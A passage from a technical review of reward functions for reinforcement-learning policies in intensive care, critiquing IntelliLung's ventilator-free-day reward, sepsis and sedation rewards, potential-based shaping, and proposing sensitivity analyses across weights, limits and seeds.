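A range score is calculated for each hour on the ventilator and the return adds up the hourly scores, so using it alone favours longer ventilation. Suppose two patients both score a steady 0.8, but one recovers and comes off the ventilator after three days and the other after ten. The first earns 57.6 points and the second 192, or 41 and 73 with an hourly discount factor of 0.99. Death has the same effect on the total as recovery, because no more points are added after either.

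The IntelliLung policy can't remove the breathing tube, since its six actions are all ventilator settings, but those settings influence when staff remove it. Under the Pennsylvania checklist, a patient on 55% oxygen isn't ready, so a policy that kept the oxygen slightly too high could prolong the stay. The designer therefore has to decide how much to reward a day off the ventilator and how much to penalize a death.

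### The IntelliLung formula

Yousuf and colleagues add two terms to the range score:

$$r_t = r_{\text{range},t} - 1 + w\,\frac{\text{VFD}}{M}$$

VFD stands for *ventilator-free days*, the days a patient spends alive and off the ventilator within a fixed period *M*, usually 28 or 30 days. The weight *w* sets how much VFD counts.

The −1 is a time penalty that cancels the highest possible range score for an hour, so a patient can't gain points just by staying in range. The first two terms add up to the negative of the weighted share of measurements that are out of range. An hour at 12/12 scores 0, and an hour at 10/12 scores −0.17. These two terms therefore don't reward shortening the stay of a patient whose readings are all in range.

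That pressure is supposed to come from the ventilator-free days. The team's main objective is to shorten ventilation, and keeping measurements in range is secondary. They prefer ventilator-free days to survival because survival also depends on the underlying disease. Leaving the ventilator sooner also spares patients infections, lung injury and diaphragm wasting, even if no more of them survive. Ventilator-free days were also the main outcome in the ICU-ROX and ACTiVE trials.

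Death and reintubation (putting the breathing tube back in) need special rules. The 2025 version counts the days from leaving the ventilator until death or reintubation. According to PaperNotes, the revised version gives zero to every patient who dies and uses a 30-day period.

| Course of the patient | VFD, 2025 rule with *M* = 28 | VFD, revised rule with *M* = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Off the ventilator after 5 days, survives | 23 | 25 |
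| Off after 5 days, reintubated on day 7 | 2 | 2 |
| Off after 5 days, dies on day 12 | 7 | 0 |
| Dies on the ventilator | 0 | 0 |
| Still on the ventilator when the period ends, survives | 0 | 0 |

The reintubation rule discourages a policy from taking patients off the ventilator before they are ready. The records contain few examples of this mistake, since only 379 of the 12,951 episodes are repeat episodes.

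The team gave partial credit for ventilator-free days before a death to separate patients who died after leaving the ventilator from those who died on it. But this rule can give a patient who died a higher return than one who survived. For example, over a 28-day period, a patient who leaves the ventilator after 3 days and dies on day 10 has 7 ventilator-free days, and so does a patient who survives after 21 days of ventilation. With *w* = 0.5 and a range score of 0.8, their discounted returns are −3.9 and −7.5. If death counts as zero ventilator-free days, the first patient's return falls to −10.3, below the survivor's.

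Even the stricter rule treats death and a month on the ventilator followed by recovery as equally bad, a value judgement few patients would share. *Parent and provider perspectives on short-term outcomes of critically ill ventilated children* (2025) notes that it is unclear which parts of such combined measures, apart from death, matter most to families. For adults, *Measuring quality-weighted hospital-free days in acute respiratory failure* (2024) criticises a related measure, days alive outside hospital, for ignoring the loss of function and quality of life that survivors care about.

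### What the formula rewards

When a patient has no ventilator-free days, the weight *w* drops out and the return depends only on the range score and the time penalty. Suppose one patient scores 0.5 and dies on the ventilator after 24 hours. Another scores 0.8 and survives after 672 hours (28 days) of ventilation. With a discount factor of 0.99, the returns are

$$-0.5 \times \frac{1-0.99^{24}}{0.01} \approx -10.7 \qquad\text{and}\qquad -0.2 \times \frac{1-0.99^{672}}{0.01} \approx -20.0$$

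The early death scores better than the long survival because death stops the hourly penalties. A 30-day period would give the survivor 2 ventilator-free days, but at *w* = 0.5 that raises the return only to −16.6.

Among survivors, the trouble is that the formula pays for ventilator-free days at every hour *on the ventilator*. A longer stay lowers the hourly payment but adds more hours of it. If *T* is the length of ventilation in hours, *r* the average range score and *M* the period in hours, the undiscounted return is

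$$G(T) = T\left[\,w\left(1-\frac{T}{M}\right) - (1-r)\right]$$

which is highest at

$$T = \frac{M}{2}\left(1 - \frac{1-r}{w}\right)$$

With *w* = 1 (chosen only for illustration), *r* = 0.8 and *M* = 672, the peak is at 269 hours, or about 11 days.

| Days on the ventilator | Return without discounting | Return at γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 35.0 | 27.9 |
| 5 | 74.6 | 43.5 |
| 11 | 107.5 | 37.8 |
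| 20 | 41.1 | 8.5 |
| 28 | −134.4 | −20.0 |

Discounting moves the peak to about six and a half days, but a patient who is off the ventilator after two days still scores well below one who needs it for five.

Yousuf and colleagues recognise that giving a final reward at every step usually favours long episodes. They argue that their version avoids this because the reward per step shrinks to zero as the stay approaches the maximum. This is true for very long stays. But until the stay reaches the length where the total reward peaks, the total still rises with each extra hour, and the average episode in their data lasts only about four days.

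The 2025 paper doesn't give the value of *w*, but PaperNotes reports 0.5 for the revised version. With that value, a 30-day period and a range score of 0.8, the peak is at 9 days without discounting and 5.7 days with discounting.

The peak exists only if *w* is greater than 1 − *r*. With *w* = 0.5, a shorter stay always gives a higher return for a patient who scores below 0.5, while a longer stay raises the return for a patient who scores 0.9, up to 12 days. This is roughly the reverse of what the reward should favour, because patients with good readings are usually closest to breathing unaided.

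The reward formula gives an incentive to prolong ventilation, but the trained IntelliLung policies may not have followed it. The estimated return under clinicians' own care was −8.83, so on average the penalties outweighed the points earned, and the incentive may have applied to relatively few patients. The cautious policy also stays close to the decisions of clinicians, who weren't trying to maximize this reward. Finally, the points for each recorded hour depend on how long the patient stayed on the ventilator under the clinicians' later decisions. A new policy can't change that recorded time, so training may not reproduce the curve above. This weakens the incentive, but it also means that the points don't measure what the new policy would achieve.

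A designer could remove the incentive by rewarding ventilator-free days once, at the end. Each extra hour of ventilation would then lower the final reward and add a penalty. Yousuf and colleagues tried this and found the result very sensitive to *w*. With a high value, the range score became irrelevant. With a low value, the final reward had little influence on early decisions unless the discount factor was closer to 1, and a higher discount factor makes the estimates less stable. A designer could also keep the hourly reward but divide it by the number of hours in the episode. Every hour would still count equally, but the total would no longer grow with the length of the stay.

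### IntelliLung's comparison with a survival reward

To test their reward, Yousuf and colleagues trained the version with binned settings on three rewards. The survival reward was +100 or −100 at the end of the episode. They averaged the Q-values in each episode and calculated the rank correlation of that average with the average range score and with episode length.

| Reward used in training | Correlation with range score | Correlation with episode length |
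|---|---|---|
| Ranges and hourly ventilator-free days | 0.37 | −0.33 |
| Survival only | −0.04 | −0.31 |
| Survival and ranges | 0.04 | −0.33 |

They conclude that their reward captures both medical objectives better, while the survival reward overwhelms the range score. The second claim is convincing for a survival reward of ±100. After discounting, the difference between surviving and dying is worth about 76 points at the start of an average-length episode, while the difference between a range score of 0.6 and one of 0.8 is worth about 12. A smaller survival reward might have allowed both to influence the policy. The revised study reportedly tried several sizes, and how much the policy depends on this weight should be tested separately.

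The correlation of 0.37 shows that the algorithm learned from the range score, but it is little evidence that patients benefit. A Q-value estimates future reward, and the range score is part of that reward, so the two should rise together if training worked at all. If a designer added a point for every hour in which the heart rate was an even number, the learned values would correlate with even heart rates. Whether the range score belongs in the reward depends on its limits and weights, and the oxygen trials suggest that a large share of it doesn't.

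In the last column, higher values went with shorter episodes, as the team wanted, but the correlation was almost the same for all three rewards. Healthier patients leave the ventilator sooner, and any sensible reward would give them higher values. The table is therefore no evidence that adding ventilator-free days made the learned values more sensitive to the length of ventilation. PaperNotes reports that in the revised study, the correlation between the learned values and ventilator-free days rose from 0.48 to 0.56. This comparison is more relevant, though ventilator-free days are also part of the reward.

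A better check would use an outcome that the reward leaves out, such as whether patients could live independently six months later. In patient records, that outcome would still depend on both the treatment and how ill the patients were, so a convincing answer needs a trial.

### Rewards for improvement

Other designers reward changes in a severity score instead of time in range. Kondrup and colleagues gave DeepVent a final reward of +1 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −1 otherwise. At each earlier four-hour step, the reward was the change in a modified APACHE II score, divided by the score's full range.

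Rewarding changes in the score removes most of the incentive to prolong treatment. Without discounting, the changes add up to the difference between the first and last scores, regardless of the number of steps. A 10-point improvement therefore gives the same total reward whether it takes one day or three, and extra days with a stable score add nothing.

Kondrup and colleagues removed the items for respiratory rate and inspired oxygen because rewarding "normal" values could stop the policy from using them as treatment. That was sensible, but the nine remaining items include no measure of oxygen in the blood. DeepVent chooses the oxygen percentage, so it is rewarded for that choice only through its effect on survival and the patient's general condition.

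The formula in the paper also has the wrong sign. It subtracts the old APACHE II score from the new one, and a higher score means a sicker patient, so as printed it rewards deterioration. The text describes a reward for improvement, and the code may well be correct.

The DeepVent evaluation is fairer than IntelliLung's in one respect, because it compares versions trained with and without the step reward on survival alone. The estimated values were 0.743 with the step reward, 0.729 without it, and 0.502 for physicians. On a scale from −1 for death to +1 for survival, a gain of 0.014 corresponds to about 0.7 more survivors per hundred patients, ignoring discounting. So the step reward seems to have helped slightly, but most of the estimated advantage over physicians doesn't depend on it.

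Kondrup and colleagues chose a discount factor of 0.75 for training. Over a full 72-hour episode of 18 steps, survival then adds at most 0.0075 to the return at the first decision, less than 1% of its undiscounted value, so early choices depend almost entirely on the change in APACHE II. Because this limit is so low, they presumably used a higher discount factor for the evaluation, or many of their episodes were much shorter.

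Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ensuring Safety in Automated Mechanical Ventilation through Offline Reinforcement Learning*, keep the ±1 for survival and split the step reward equally between improvement in APACHE II, this time with the right sign, and a fall in driving pressure, which they use as an indicator of lung injury. The driving pressure term fills a gap in the IntelliLung range score, which has no direct measure of strain on the lungs. But driving pressure follows directly from the ventilator settings, so a policy can earn that half at once by turning the pressure down, whether or not the patient then gets enough air. The APACHE II half and the survival reward have to offset this incentive.

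They trained a transformer, a neural network that can use the patient's recent history, on records from 11,585 patients. They tested it on 98 "digital twins", computer models of the heart and lungs calibrated with data from a hospital in Aachen. The safety targets were a PaO2 of at least 60 mmHg, a PaCO2 of at most 60 mmHg and a peak airway pressure of at most 35 cmH2O.

| Policy | Estimated return from records | All safety targets met in simulation |
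|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 0.46 | 43.9% |
| DeepVent | 0.79 | 34.7% |
| Transformer | 0.87 | 48.0% |

DeepVent had a much higher estimated return than clinicians but met the safety targets less often. The simulation can't show who would have survived, and its targets are limits that somebody chose, but the result should still make designers wary of judging a mixed reward by its total. The transformer did better on both measures, but its reward and architecture both differed from DeepVent's, so the driving-pressure term may not be the reason.

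### The sepsis reward and its loophole

The best-known mixture comes from the treatment of sepsis, a severe infection with organ failure. Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, trained a policy to choose doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressors every four hours. It gets +15 if the patient survives the stay in intensive care and −15 if not. At each earlier step, the reward is

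$$-0.025\cdot\mathbf{1}[\text{SOFA unchanged and above 0}] \;-\; 0.125\,\Delta\text{SOFA} \;-\; 2\tanh(\Delta\text{lactate})$$

where Δ is the change since the previous step. A rise in lactate is a bad sign. The function tanh is close to its input for small changes and levels off at 1 for large ones. Raghu and colleagues included it so that a single jump in lactate couldn't rival the reward for survival.

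The constants weight lactate surprisingly heavily relative to SOFA. If lactate is in mmol/l, a rise of 1 lowers the reward by 1.52 points, about as much as a 12-point rise in SOFA. The whole SOFA scale has only 24 points, so going from healthy organs to complete failure of all six systems lowers the reward less than two such rises in lactate do.

The cap also lets a sudden deterioration followed by a slow recovery score higher than no deterioration. Suppose a patient's lactate jumps from 2 to 6 in one step and then falls by 1 in each of the next four. The jump subtracts 2.0 points and the four falls add 6.1, so the patient returns to the starting level with a net gain of 4.1 points, before discounting and the small penalty for an unchanged SOFA. There is no sign that the policy learned to cause such deteriorations, and the records probably offer little opportunity to learn this. But the net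 gain is more than a quarter of the reward for survival, even though the designers scaled the per-step rewards to stay well below the survival reward.

The policy also behaved oddly for patients with a SOFA score above 15, recommending lower doses than physicians gave. Raghu and colleagues attribute this to the small number of such patients and advise against relying on the policy for them. In *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues (2021) relay an explanation that also involves the reward. The sickest patients nearly always received aggressive treatment, and their poor SOFA scores lowered the reward that followed it. The records contain almost no examples of such patients going untreated, so the algorithm could not learn that leaving them untreated would have been worse.

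Penalties for bad readings in a ventilation reward could bias a policy in the same way. Clinicians give high PEEP and high oxygen to patients with failing lungs, whose range scores are low whatever the treatment. The state includes blood gases and other measures of illness, which should partly correct for this.

### Adding step rewards without changing the goal

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which step rewards a designer can add without changing the best policy. They trace several well-known failures of reward design to step rewards that break their rule. The rule starts with a *potential* Φ, which is any function that assigns a number to each state. The step reward for moving from state *s* to state *s′* is then

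$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Over an episode, each intermediate state's potential is added once and subtracted once, and after discounting the two terms cancel. If the potential is zero once the episode has ended, only −Φ of the starting state remains. Treatment can't change the starting state, so every policy's return shifts by the same amount and the best policy doesn't change.

A range score can serve as the potential. The next table shows this for two patients over three hours, with a discount factor of 0.99. Both start with a score of 0.5 and leave the ventilator at the end of the third hour.

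| Range scores | Hour 1 | Hour 2 | Hour 3 | Discounted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.75, 1 | 0.2425 | 0.24 | −1 | −0.5 |
| 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | −0.2525 | −0.0025 | −0.25 | −0.5 |

The first patient earns points for each improvement, which gives the algorithm quick feedback, and loses them in the final hour. The guarantee depends on that deduction, even though it looks perverse. Without it, the reward would include a bonus for good readings in the final hour, which might be a reasonable goal but would be a new one.

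IntelliLung's range score doesn't have this form, because it depends only on the current readings, while *F* also depends on the next state. If a patient might move from one state to several others, the score can equal *F* only if all those next states have the same potential. If this applies to every state, the potential must be constant, and so must the range score. An hourly range score that varies is therefore a separate goal, and it can outweigh survival.

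The time penalty fails the test too. A constant potential of 100 gives a step reward of −1 for every hour except the last, which gets −100. The IntelliLung penalty is −1 in the last hour as well, so it is equivalent to a proper shaping reward plus a bonus of 99 points for ending the episode, however it ends. This is why an early death can score higher than a long survival. Subtracting 99 points at death would cancel the bonus for deaths and keep it for recoveries. A smaller deduction may be enough, because the range score offsets part of the penalty. At a steady score of 0.8, the remaining penalties can never add up to more than 20 points, so a deduction of 20 would offset them. Keeping the deduction small matters because a survival reward of ±100 overwhelmed the range score in the team's comparison.

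The sepsis reward breaks the shaping rule because it uses tanh and penalises an unchanged score. Riachi and colleagues also criticise a later sepsis reward for breaking the rule. That reward, based on the fall in a patient's predicted risk of death, comes close because it is also a difference between two states, but it lacks the discount factor. DeepVent's step reward also lacks the discount factor. With its sign corrected and a discount factor of 0.75, it equals a proper shaping reward plus a penalty at every step equal to a quarter of the patient's normalised APACHE II score. This penalty shrinks as the discount factor approaches 1.

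Ng and colleagues proved that, apart from rescaling the whole reward, this is the only form that is safe without further assumptions about how the environment responds. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) describes the full set of changes that preserve the best policy in a given task. To use the other changes, a designer would have to know more about how patients respond to treatment, which the software is supposed to learn.

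If readings matter only because they lead to survival and an early end to ventilation, the range score is better used as a potential. A badly placed limit could then slow learning but couldn't change what the policy should aim for. For example, an upper PaO2 limit of 80 mmHg would do far less damage in a potential than it does as a goal. But if a designer believes that low blood pressure causes harm that isn't reflected in survival or ventilator-free days, such as lasting kidney damage, then avoiding low blood pressure belongs in the reward as a goal, with a justified weight.

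The guarantee covers the best possible policy, which offline training rarely finds. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several learning algorithms, shaping has exactly the same effect as starting with Q-values equal to the potential. Shaping gives the algorithm a better first guess but no new information about patients. When a neural network is trained on a fixed set of records, the first guess may still influence the result, especially for treatments that clinicians seldom used. Conservative Q-learning lowers the estimates for those treatments by an amount that can depend on the scale of the rewards, so adding a potential might change which policy it learns.

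## Testing how much the policy depends on the chosen numbers

Even a careful panel leaves many numbers in a target-range reward open to dispute. One specialist might set the lower MAP limit at 60 mmHg and another at 65, and both choices could be defensible. To test whether such disagreements matter, the designer runs a sensitivity analysis, changing the numbers within reasonable bounds and checking whether the software recommends different treatment. If it does, somebody has to settle the disagreement before clinicians use the recommendations for real patients.

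### A procedure for the test

1. List the plausible values of every limit and weight before training starts, so that the results can't influence the list. For the weights, use the panel members' individual answers, because an average hides their disagreement.
2. Draw about 50 combinations at random from the list.
3. Train at least five policies on each combination, changing only the random seed. The seed determines the network's starting values and the order in which it sees the data.
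4. Let every policy recommend settings for the same test patients, and compare the recommendations hour by hour.
5. Score every policy under all 50 rewards, not just the one it learned from.
6. Repeat the test with an algorithm that departs further from what clinicians usually do.

For IntelliLung, the list might contain three upper limits for PaO2 (80, 100 and 150 mmHg) and two lower ones (55 and 60). It might also contain two lower limits for MAP (60 and 65), three for heart rate (50, 60 and 70) and three for pH (7.20, 7.25 and 7.30). That makes 108 combinations even without varying the weights, so drawing combinations at random is more practical than trying them all. Training on fifty random combinations with five seeds each gives 250 policies.

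Training policies with the same reward but different random seeds shows how much they differ by chance. If these policies recommend the same PEEP in 80% of hours, but policies trained with different rewards do so in only 60%, the reward has an effect beyond chance. If both figures are 60%, the test has detected no effect of the reward, but the policies also vary too much between seeds to use at the bedside.

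Comparing totals can hide differences between policies, because two policies can recommend high PEEP equally often but for different patients. The size of each difference also matters, since a PEEP of 8 instead of 14 cmH2O is important, while 8 instead of 9 rarely is. Splitting the results by severity helps too, because policies may agree on the many stable patients but disagree on the few in danger.

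### Rescoring policies under new weights and limits

Step 5 is cheaper than it looks, because the range score is a weighted average. If a policy keeps measurement *i* in range for a share *p* of the time, its average hourly score is

$$\frac{\sum_i w_i\,p_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Anyone who knows the shares can work out the score for any set of weights without going back to the patient data.

Suppose that policy A keeps oxygen in range 90% of the time and MAP 70% of the time. Policy B achieves 80% and 85%, and the two are equal on everything else. If *s* is oxygen's share of the joint weight of oxygen and MAP, policy A scores higher when

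$$0.90\,s + 0.70\,(1-s) > 0.80\,s + 0.85\,(1-s)$$

which simplifies to *s* > 0.60.

| Weights | Oxygen's share | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| IntelliLung (three oxygen measurements at 2, MAP at 1) | 86% | 0.871 | 0.807 |
| Equal weights, oxygen counted three times | 75% | 0.850 | 0.813 |
| Break-even | 60% | 0.820 | 0.820 |
| Equal weights, oxygen counted once | 50% | 0.800 | 0.825 |

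IntelliLung's weights favour policy A. Equal weights favour policy B, but only if the designer has first merged the three oxygen readings into one.

The 60% threshold is more informative than the percentage of random weight sets that favour policy A, because that percentage depends on how the designer drew the weights. Clinicians can also discuss the threshold directly, by asking whether an hour of oxygen out of range is at least one and a half times as bad as an hour of MAP out of range.

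Changed limits are harder to handle, because the time in range doesn't show where the other readings were. Suppose that the same two policies had these oxygen saturations:

| | Below 88% | 88–96% | Above 96% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 8% | 90% | 2% |
| Policy B | 4% | 80% | 16% |

If the designer removes the upper limit, as the oxygen trials suggest, policy A keeps oxygen in range 92% of the time and policy B 96%. Policy B is now better on both oxygen and MAP, so it scores higher with any weights. The new percentages can't be calculated from the original 90% and 80%. The designer has to return to the raw values, or record in advance how much time each policy spends in narrow bands, such as 85–87% and 88–90%, and then add up the bands inside the new range.

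When working from past records, the designer has to estimate a new policy's time in range, for example by running fitted Q evaluation with a single measurement's indicator as the reward. For each policy, one estimate per range then covers every set of weights. IntelliLung's list has 17 different ranges, six of them for PaO2, so 250 policies require 4,250 estimates instead of 12,500. With neural networks, the sum of the separate estimates only approximates a direct estimate of the total. A reward that deducts extra when two problems occur together also needs an estimate of how often that happens.

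Rescoring ranks the policies that already exist. It can't show what the algorithm would have learned from a different reward, so it doesn't replace the retraining in step 3.

### Ventilator policies under six weightings

In *Reinforcement learning for intensive care medicine*, Roggeveen, el Hassouni and colleagues (2024) call this kind of rescoring *cross off-policy evaluation*. They trained policies to choose PEEP and FiO2 every hour, using records of 1,118 intensive-care admissions of Dutch patients with COVID-19. The reward has an interim part for gas exchange and a final part for survival, length of stay and where the patient went afterwards. They multiplied the interim part by one of six weights (0.25, 0.5, 1, 2, 4 or 8) and trained 69,120 models in total.

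Each model produced two policies. One always picks the action with the highest estimated value, and the other can move PEEP and FiO2 only one step from their current settings. Of the 138,240 policies, 17,182 performed well in the first evaluation. The team then scored those under the other five weights, and only 9,635 still did well. For the other 44%, the good result depended on the weight used to evaluate them.

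All the training took about seven days on one computer with two graphics cards. The IntelliLung data are larger, but a test with 250 policies should still be feasible.

The exact figure of 44% depends on the pass mark and on the six weights chosen, which don't cover the possibilities evenly. According to the study's supplement, *Reward Function Formulation for Reinforcement Learning Model*, a ventilated patient whose ratio of PaO2 to FiO2 holds steady between 150 and 300 mmHg earns 1 point an hour. Over an average admission of 12.8 days, that comes to 307 points, ignoring discounting and the reward's other gas-exchange term. Leaving intensive care alive after that time and then going home earns 200 points. For such a patient, the interim reward outweighs the reward for the final outcome at four of the six weights.

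A bad policy can also score well in cross-evaluation. All six scores come from the same estimation method and the same roughly 335 test patients, so a policy that looks good because of a few lucky cases will probably look good under every weight. Roggeveen and colleagues describe a model that did well in both rounds but consistently undervalued one combination of settings, a PEEP of 10–14 cmH2O with 80–100% oxygen. They found this by inspecting the values it assigned to each combination. The model's recommendations looked clinically reasonable, but the team considers the bias a possible reason to reject it.

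They also say the method should be used only when each part of the reward represents a good outcome by itself. IntelliLung's range score doesn't clearly meet this condition, because trials have found no benefit from its upper oxygen limits. A policy could do well at every weighting of that score against survival and still turn down oxygen with no benefit to patients.

### Sepsis doses under different rewards, time steps and seeds

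The most thorough test of design choices concerns sepsis treatment. Lu, Shahn and colleagues (2020), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?*, trained policies on data from 7,956 patients to choose among 25 combinations of intravenous fluid and vasopressor doses. They started from a design based on earlier studies and changed one part at a time to an alternative that a reasonable researcher might have chosen.

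| Change | Effect on the recommended doses |
|---|---|
| Reward for long-term outcomes instead of the hourly change in predicted risk of death | High fluid doses more often; in one version, the maximum dose 40% of the time |
| Steps of four hours instead of one | Vasopressors 40% more often; fluid alone 34% less often |
| Past treatment left out of the state | Vasopressors at every step |
| A different, equally standard network for summarising the patient's history | Fluids more often |
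| A different random seed | Noticeably different vasopressor doses |

The effect of the random seed is the most worrying. Policies trained with different seeds had similar estimated values but recommended different doses, so the estimates gave no reason to prefer one policy over another. If a research team trains a policy with only one seed and publishes it, the doses it recommends may partly reflect chance.

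The comparison of rewards is harder to interpret than the others. For that experiment, Lu and colleagues trained for 15,000 steps instead of 100,000, and they used a different method to select the best of five runs for the long-term rewards. Some of the difference in results may therefore come from the training procedure. The long-term rewards also produced much more variation between seeds. The team compared how often each dose occurred across all patients, which can miss differences in which patients receive it.

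They suggest looking for situations in which policies from many designs agree, and having specialists examine those recommendations. A ventilator system could apply this by giving advice only when, say, 45 of 50 reward versions lead to the same setting. It would give advice less often, but clinicians would know the advice didn't depend on one disputed number.

The choice of reward also affects which algorithm looks best. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, compared ten ways of choosing sepsis treatment under three rewards: survival alone, the SOFA and lactate reward of Raghu and colleagues, and the ward alarm score NEWS2. They used nine performance measures, 13 patient groups and five random seeds, for a total of 17,550 evaluations. On the full test set, conservative Q-learning came first most often under the survival reward, and an ordinary deep Q-network came first most often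 under NEWS2. Under the SOFA reward, a network that imitated doctors came first more often than any reinforcement learning method.

The team included some deliberately foolish policies as a check. Under the NEWS2 reward, one common estimator rated random doses better than clinicians' own treatment (−3.84 versus −4.39, where higher is better). Another estimator ranked giving everyone the maximum dose second of the ten policies. Neither result is credible, so small differences between serious policies on the same measures deserve little trust. Any sensitivity analysis should include a few such foolish policies. If random ventilator settings score well under some version of the reward, that version's scores can't show which policy is better.

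Luo and colleagues also found that the reward affects the accuracy of the value estimates. Under the survival and SOFA rewards, which end with a large gain or loss, the biggest errors occurred where the estimated value was high. The smoother NEWS2 reward didn't show this pattern. A policy's ranking may therefore change between rewards because its value is harder to estimate under one of them, even if it performs equally well under both.

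*Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026), a more recent sepsis study, isolates the effect of the reward better by using the same algorithm, network and training settings for every reward, including versions of the three that Luo's team tested. Designers should do the same, but with several random seeds per reward, because identical settings don't remove the variation that Lu's team found.

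### Adding survival to a sedation reward

Some choices, such as whether the reward includes survival at all, matter more than the exact value of a weight. In *On Safer Reinforcement Learning Policies for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care*, Romero-Hernández and Camara (2026) used records from 47,144 intensive-care stays to train two policies that choose hourly doses of opioids and three kinds of sedative. They trained one only to reduce reported pain and the other to reduce both pain and deaths up to 30 days after discharge, with ten times as much weight on death.

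The researchers then measured how closely the actual doses given to patients outside the training data had matched each policy. Patients whose doses were closer to either policy reported less pain, but they died more often when the match was to the pain-only policy and less often when it was to the other policy. For patients with many other illnesses, the pain-only policy recommended more opioid, while the other policy limited opioids and recommended more of the sedative propofol.

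This doesn't show that the pain-only policy would kill patients, because its doses resembled those that clinicians give to people with more illnesses, who are more likely to die anyway. Romero-Hernández and Camara describe the effects as modest and the evidence as observational. Pain scores are also hard to interpret in deeply sedated patients.

Even so, the comparison shows that two defensible objectives can produce policies that choose different drugs for the sickest patients, although both policies agreed closely with clinicians on average. A full sensitivity analysis would also try ratios between 0 and 10. If the opioid doses changed abruptly at a ratio of 0.5, for example, clinicians would know which trade-off to discuss.

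### Training harder on a flawed reward

A reward may also seem harmless only because the algorithm hasn't optimized it very far. Patient records can't show what further optimization would do, but designers can test this in a simulator, where they know the true objective and can check how well the policy meets it.

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt built nine *proxies*, which are imperfect rewards that stand in for a true objective. They used simulations of traffic, an epidemic, glucose control and a video game, and trained neural networks of increasing size on each proxy. Larger networks usually earned more proxy reward, but for five of the nine proxies they did worse on the true objective. In four of those five cases, the policy's behaviour changed suddenly at a certain network size, so results from smaller networks gave little warning of the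 change.

Four of the nine proxies measured the right things with the wrong weights. Only one of these made the true objective worse as networks grew, though another did with longer training. The other five proxies measured something different from the true objective, or measured it in only part of the system, and four of them made it worse as networks grew. Nine cases are too few for a general rule, but they suggest that a designer who varies only the weights may be testing for the less dangerous kind of mistake.

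In the glucose simulation, the proxy was a medical index of risk and the true objective was the patient's expected cost. Larger networks reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. At $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin, the treatment they chose was more expensive overall. Many patients would gladly accept that result, which counts as a failure only from the viewpoint the researchers chose, that of someone who can't afford the insulin.

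In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) swapped the roles, using cost as the proxy and health risk as the true objective. They started from a base policy under which the two were correlated.

| Policy | True reward (thousands, higher is better) |
|---|---|
| Base policy | −72.6 |
| Trained on cost alone | −599.0 |
| Trained on cost, with a penalty for unfamiliar doses | −74.8 |
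| Trained on cost, with a penalty for unfamiliar combinations of patient state and dose | −47.6 |
| Trained directly on health risk | −43.4 |

The policy trained on cost alone was far worse for health than the base policy, because the correlation no longer held once the policy brought patients into previously rare states. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes the same failure in its version of this simulation. A range score's correlation with survival in past records could fail in the same way.

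A penalty for unfamiliar doses prevented most of the damage but didn't improve on the base policy. A policy can give slightly less insulin than usual at every step, and although each change looks harmless, glucose can eventually drift far outside the healthy range. A penalty that also accounted for the states patients reached worked better. IntelliLung's coverage measure compares recommended settings with what clinicians did for similar patients, so it could miss the same gradual drift.

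The cautious IntelliLung policy stays close to clinicians' habits, which limits how much any reward can change it. Even if its recommendations stay stable when the chosen numbers change, those of a bolder policy trained on the same reward may still change more, so the bolder policy needs its own test, which is the reason for step 6.

### When every tested reward shares a mistake

Suppose a designer tries 50 sets of weights for IntelliLung, and the policy turns down the oxygen of patients at 97% saturation every time. The result is stable, but every version of the reward includes the upper saturation limit and so rewards lowering the oxygen. Changing the weights therefore can't reveal a bad limit. Nor can changing the limits reveal that the score omits lung injury. Yousuf and colleagues compared three rewards, but the two that included a range score used the same ranges, so the comparison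 couldn't test the choice of ranges.

The supplement to the Dutch study contains a possible example. As printed, *Reward Function Formulation for Reinforcement Learning Model* subtracts a point when a low ratio of PaO2 to FiO2 rises by more than 20% and adds a point when it falls by more than 20%. The signs appear to be reversed, because a rise means better oxygenation. This may be only a typing error, but if the code has the same signs, so do all six versions of the reward. A policy could then pass the cross-evaluation while earning points for worsening oxygenation.

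Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, try to make policies less dependent on the reward by training them against the worst reward that still has a given correlation with the designer's proxy. One version of the method is limited by its assumption that the true reward is a weighted sum of known items and that only the weights are uncertain. A designer who uses target ranges and varies only the weights makes the same assumption.

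This version did well when the assumption held. Its advantage shrank when the true reward included items left out of training, such as the political cost of a lockdown in the epidemic simulation. The more general version, which makes no assumption about the items, lost little of its advantage. Liu and colleagues also scored finished policies under 1,000 random weight sets at each level of correlation and reported the average and the spread. This is a good model for step 5, but it also covers only the items on the list.

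A designer can look for shared mistakes by including a few rewards that differ in more than their weights. For IntelliLung, one reward could have no upper oxygen limits, another could add a penalty for large breaths, and a third could ignore blood gas measurements more than two hours old. If the recommendations change far more under these rewards than under new weights, the weights were not the main problem.

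Recommendations can also stay stable because the reward hardly affects them. An algorithm that mostly copies clinicians will recommend similar settings whatever the reward. One way to check is to shuffle the hourly scores at random among patients and train the algorithm on the shuffled scores. If the recommendations barely change, the earlier stability came from copying clinicians and is not evidence for the chosen numbers.

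Other errors come from the data and affect every reward equally. In Lu's study, policies gave vasopressors to patients with mild organ failure five to seven times as often as doctors did, and rarely gave the sickest patients the high doses that doctors considered necessary. This happened with both network designs the team examined. The researchers suspect that the algorithm hadn't properly accounted for how ill the patients were, and changing the reward would not supply that missing information.

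### What to report

Zhao (2026) argues in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* that sensitivity to reward definitions should be a primary analysis. If small changes to the reward lead to very different policies, the study has, in Zhao's words, "discovered a specification problem, not selected a winner". The review proposes a standard record for each study that lists every part of the reward, who chose it, and at least one test that varies important weights or time horizons.

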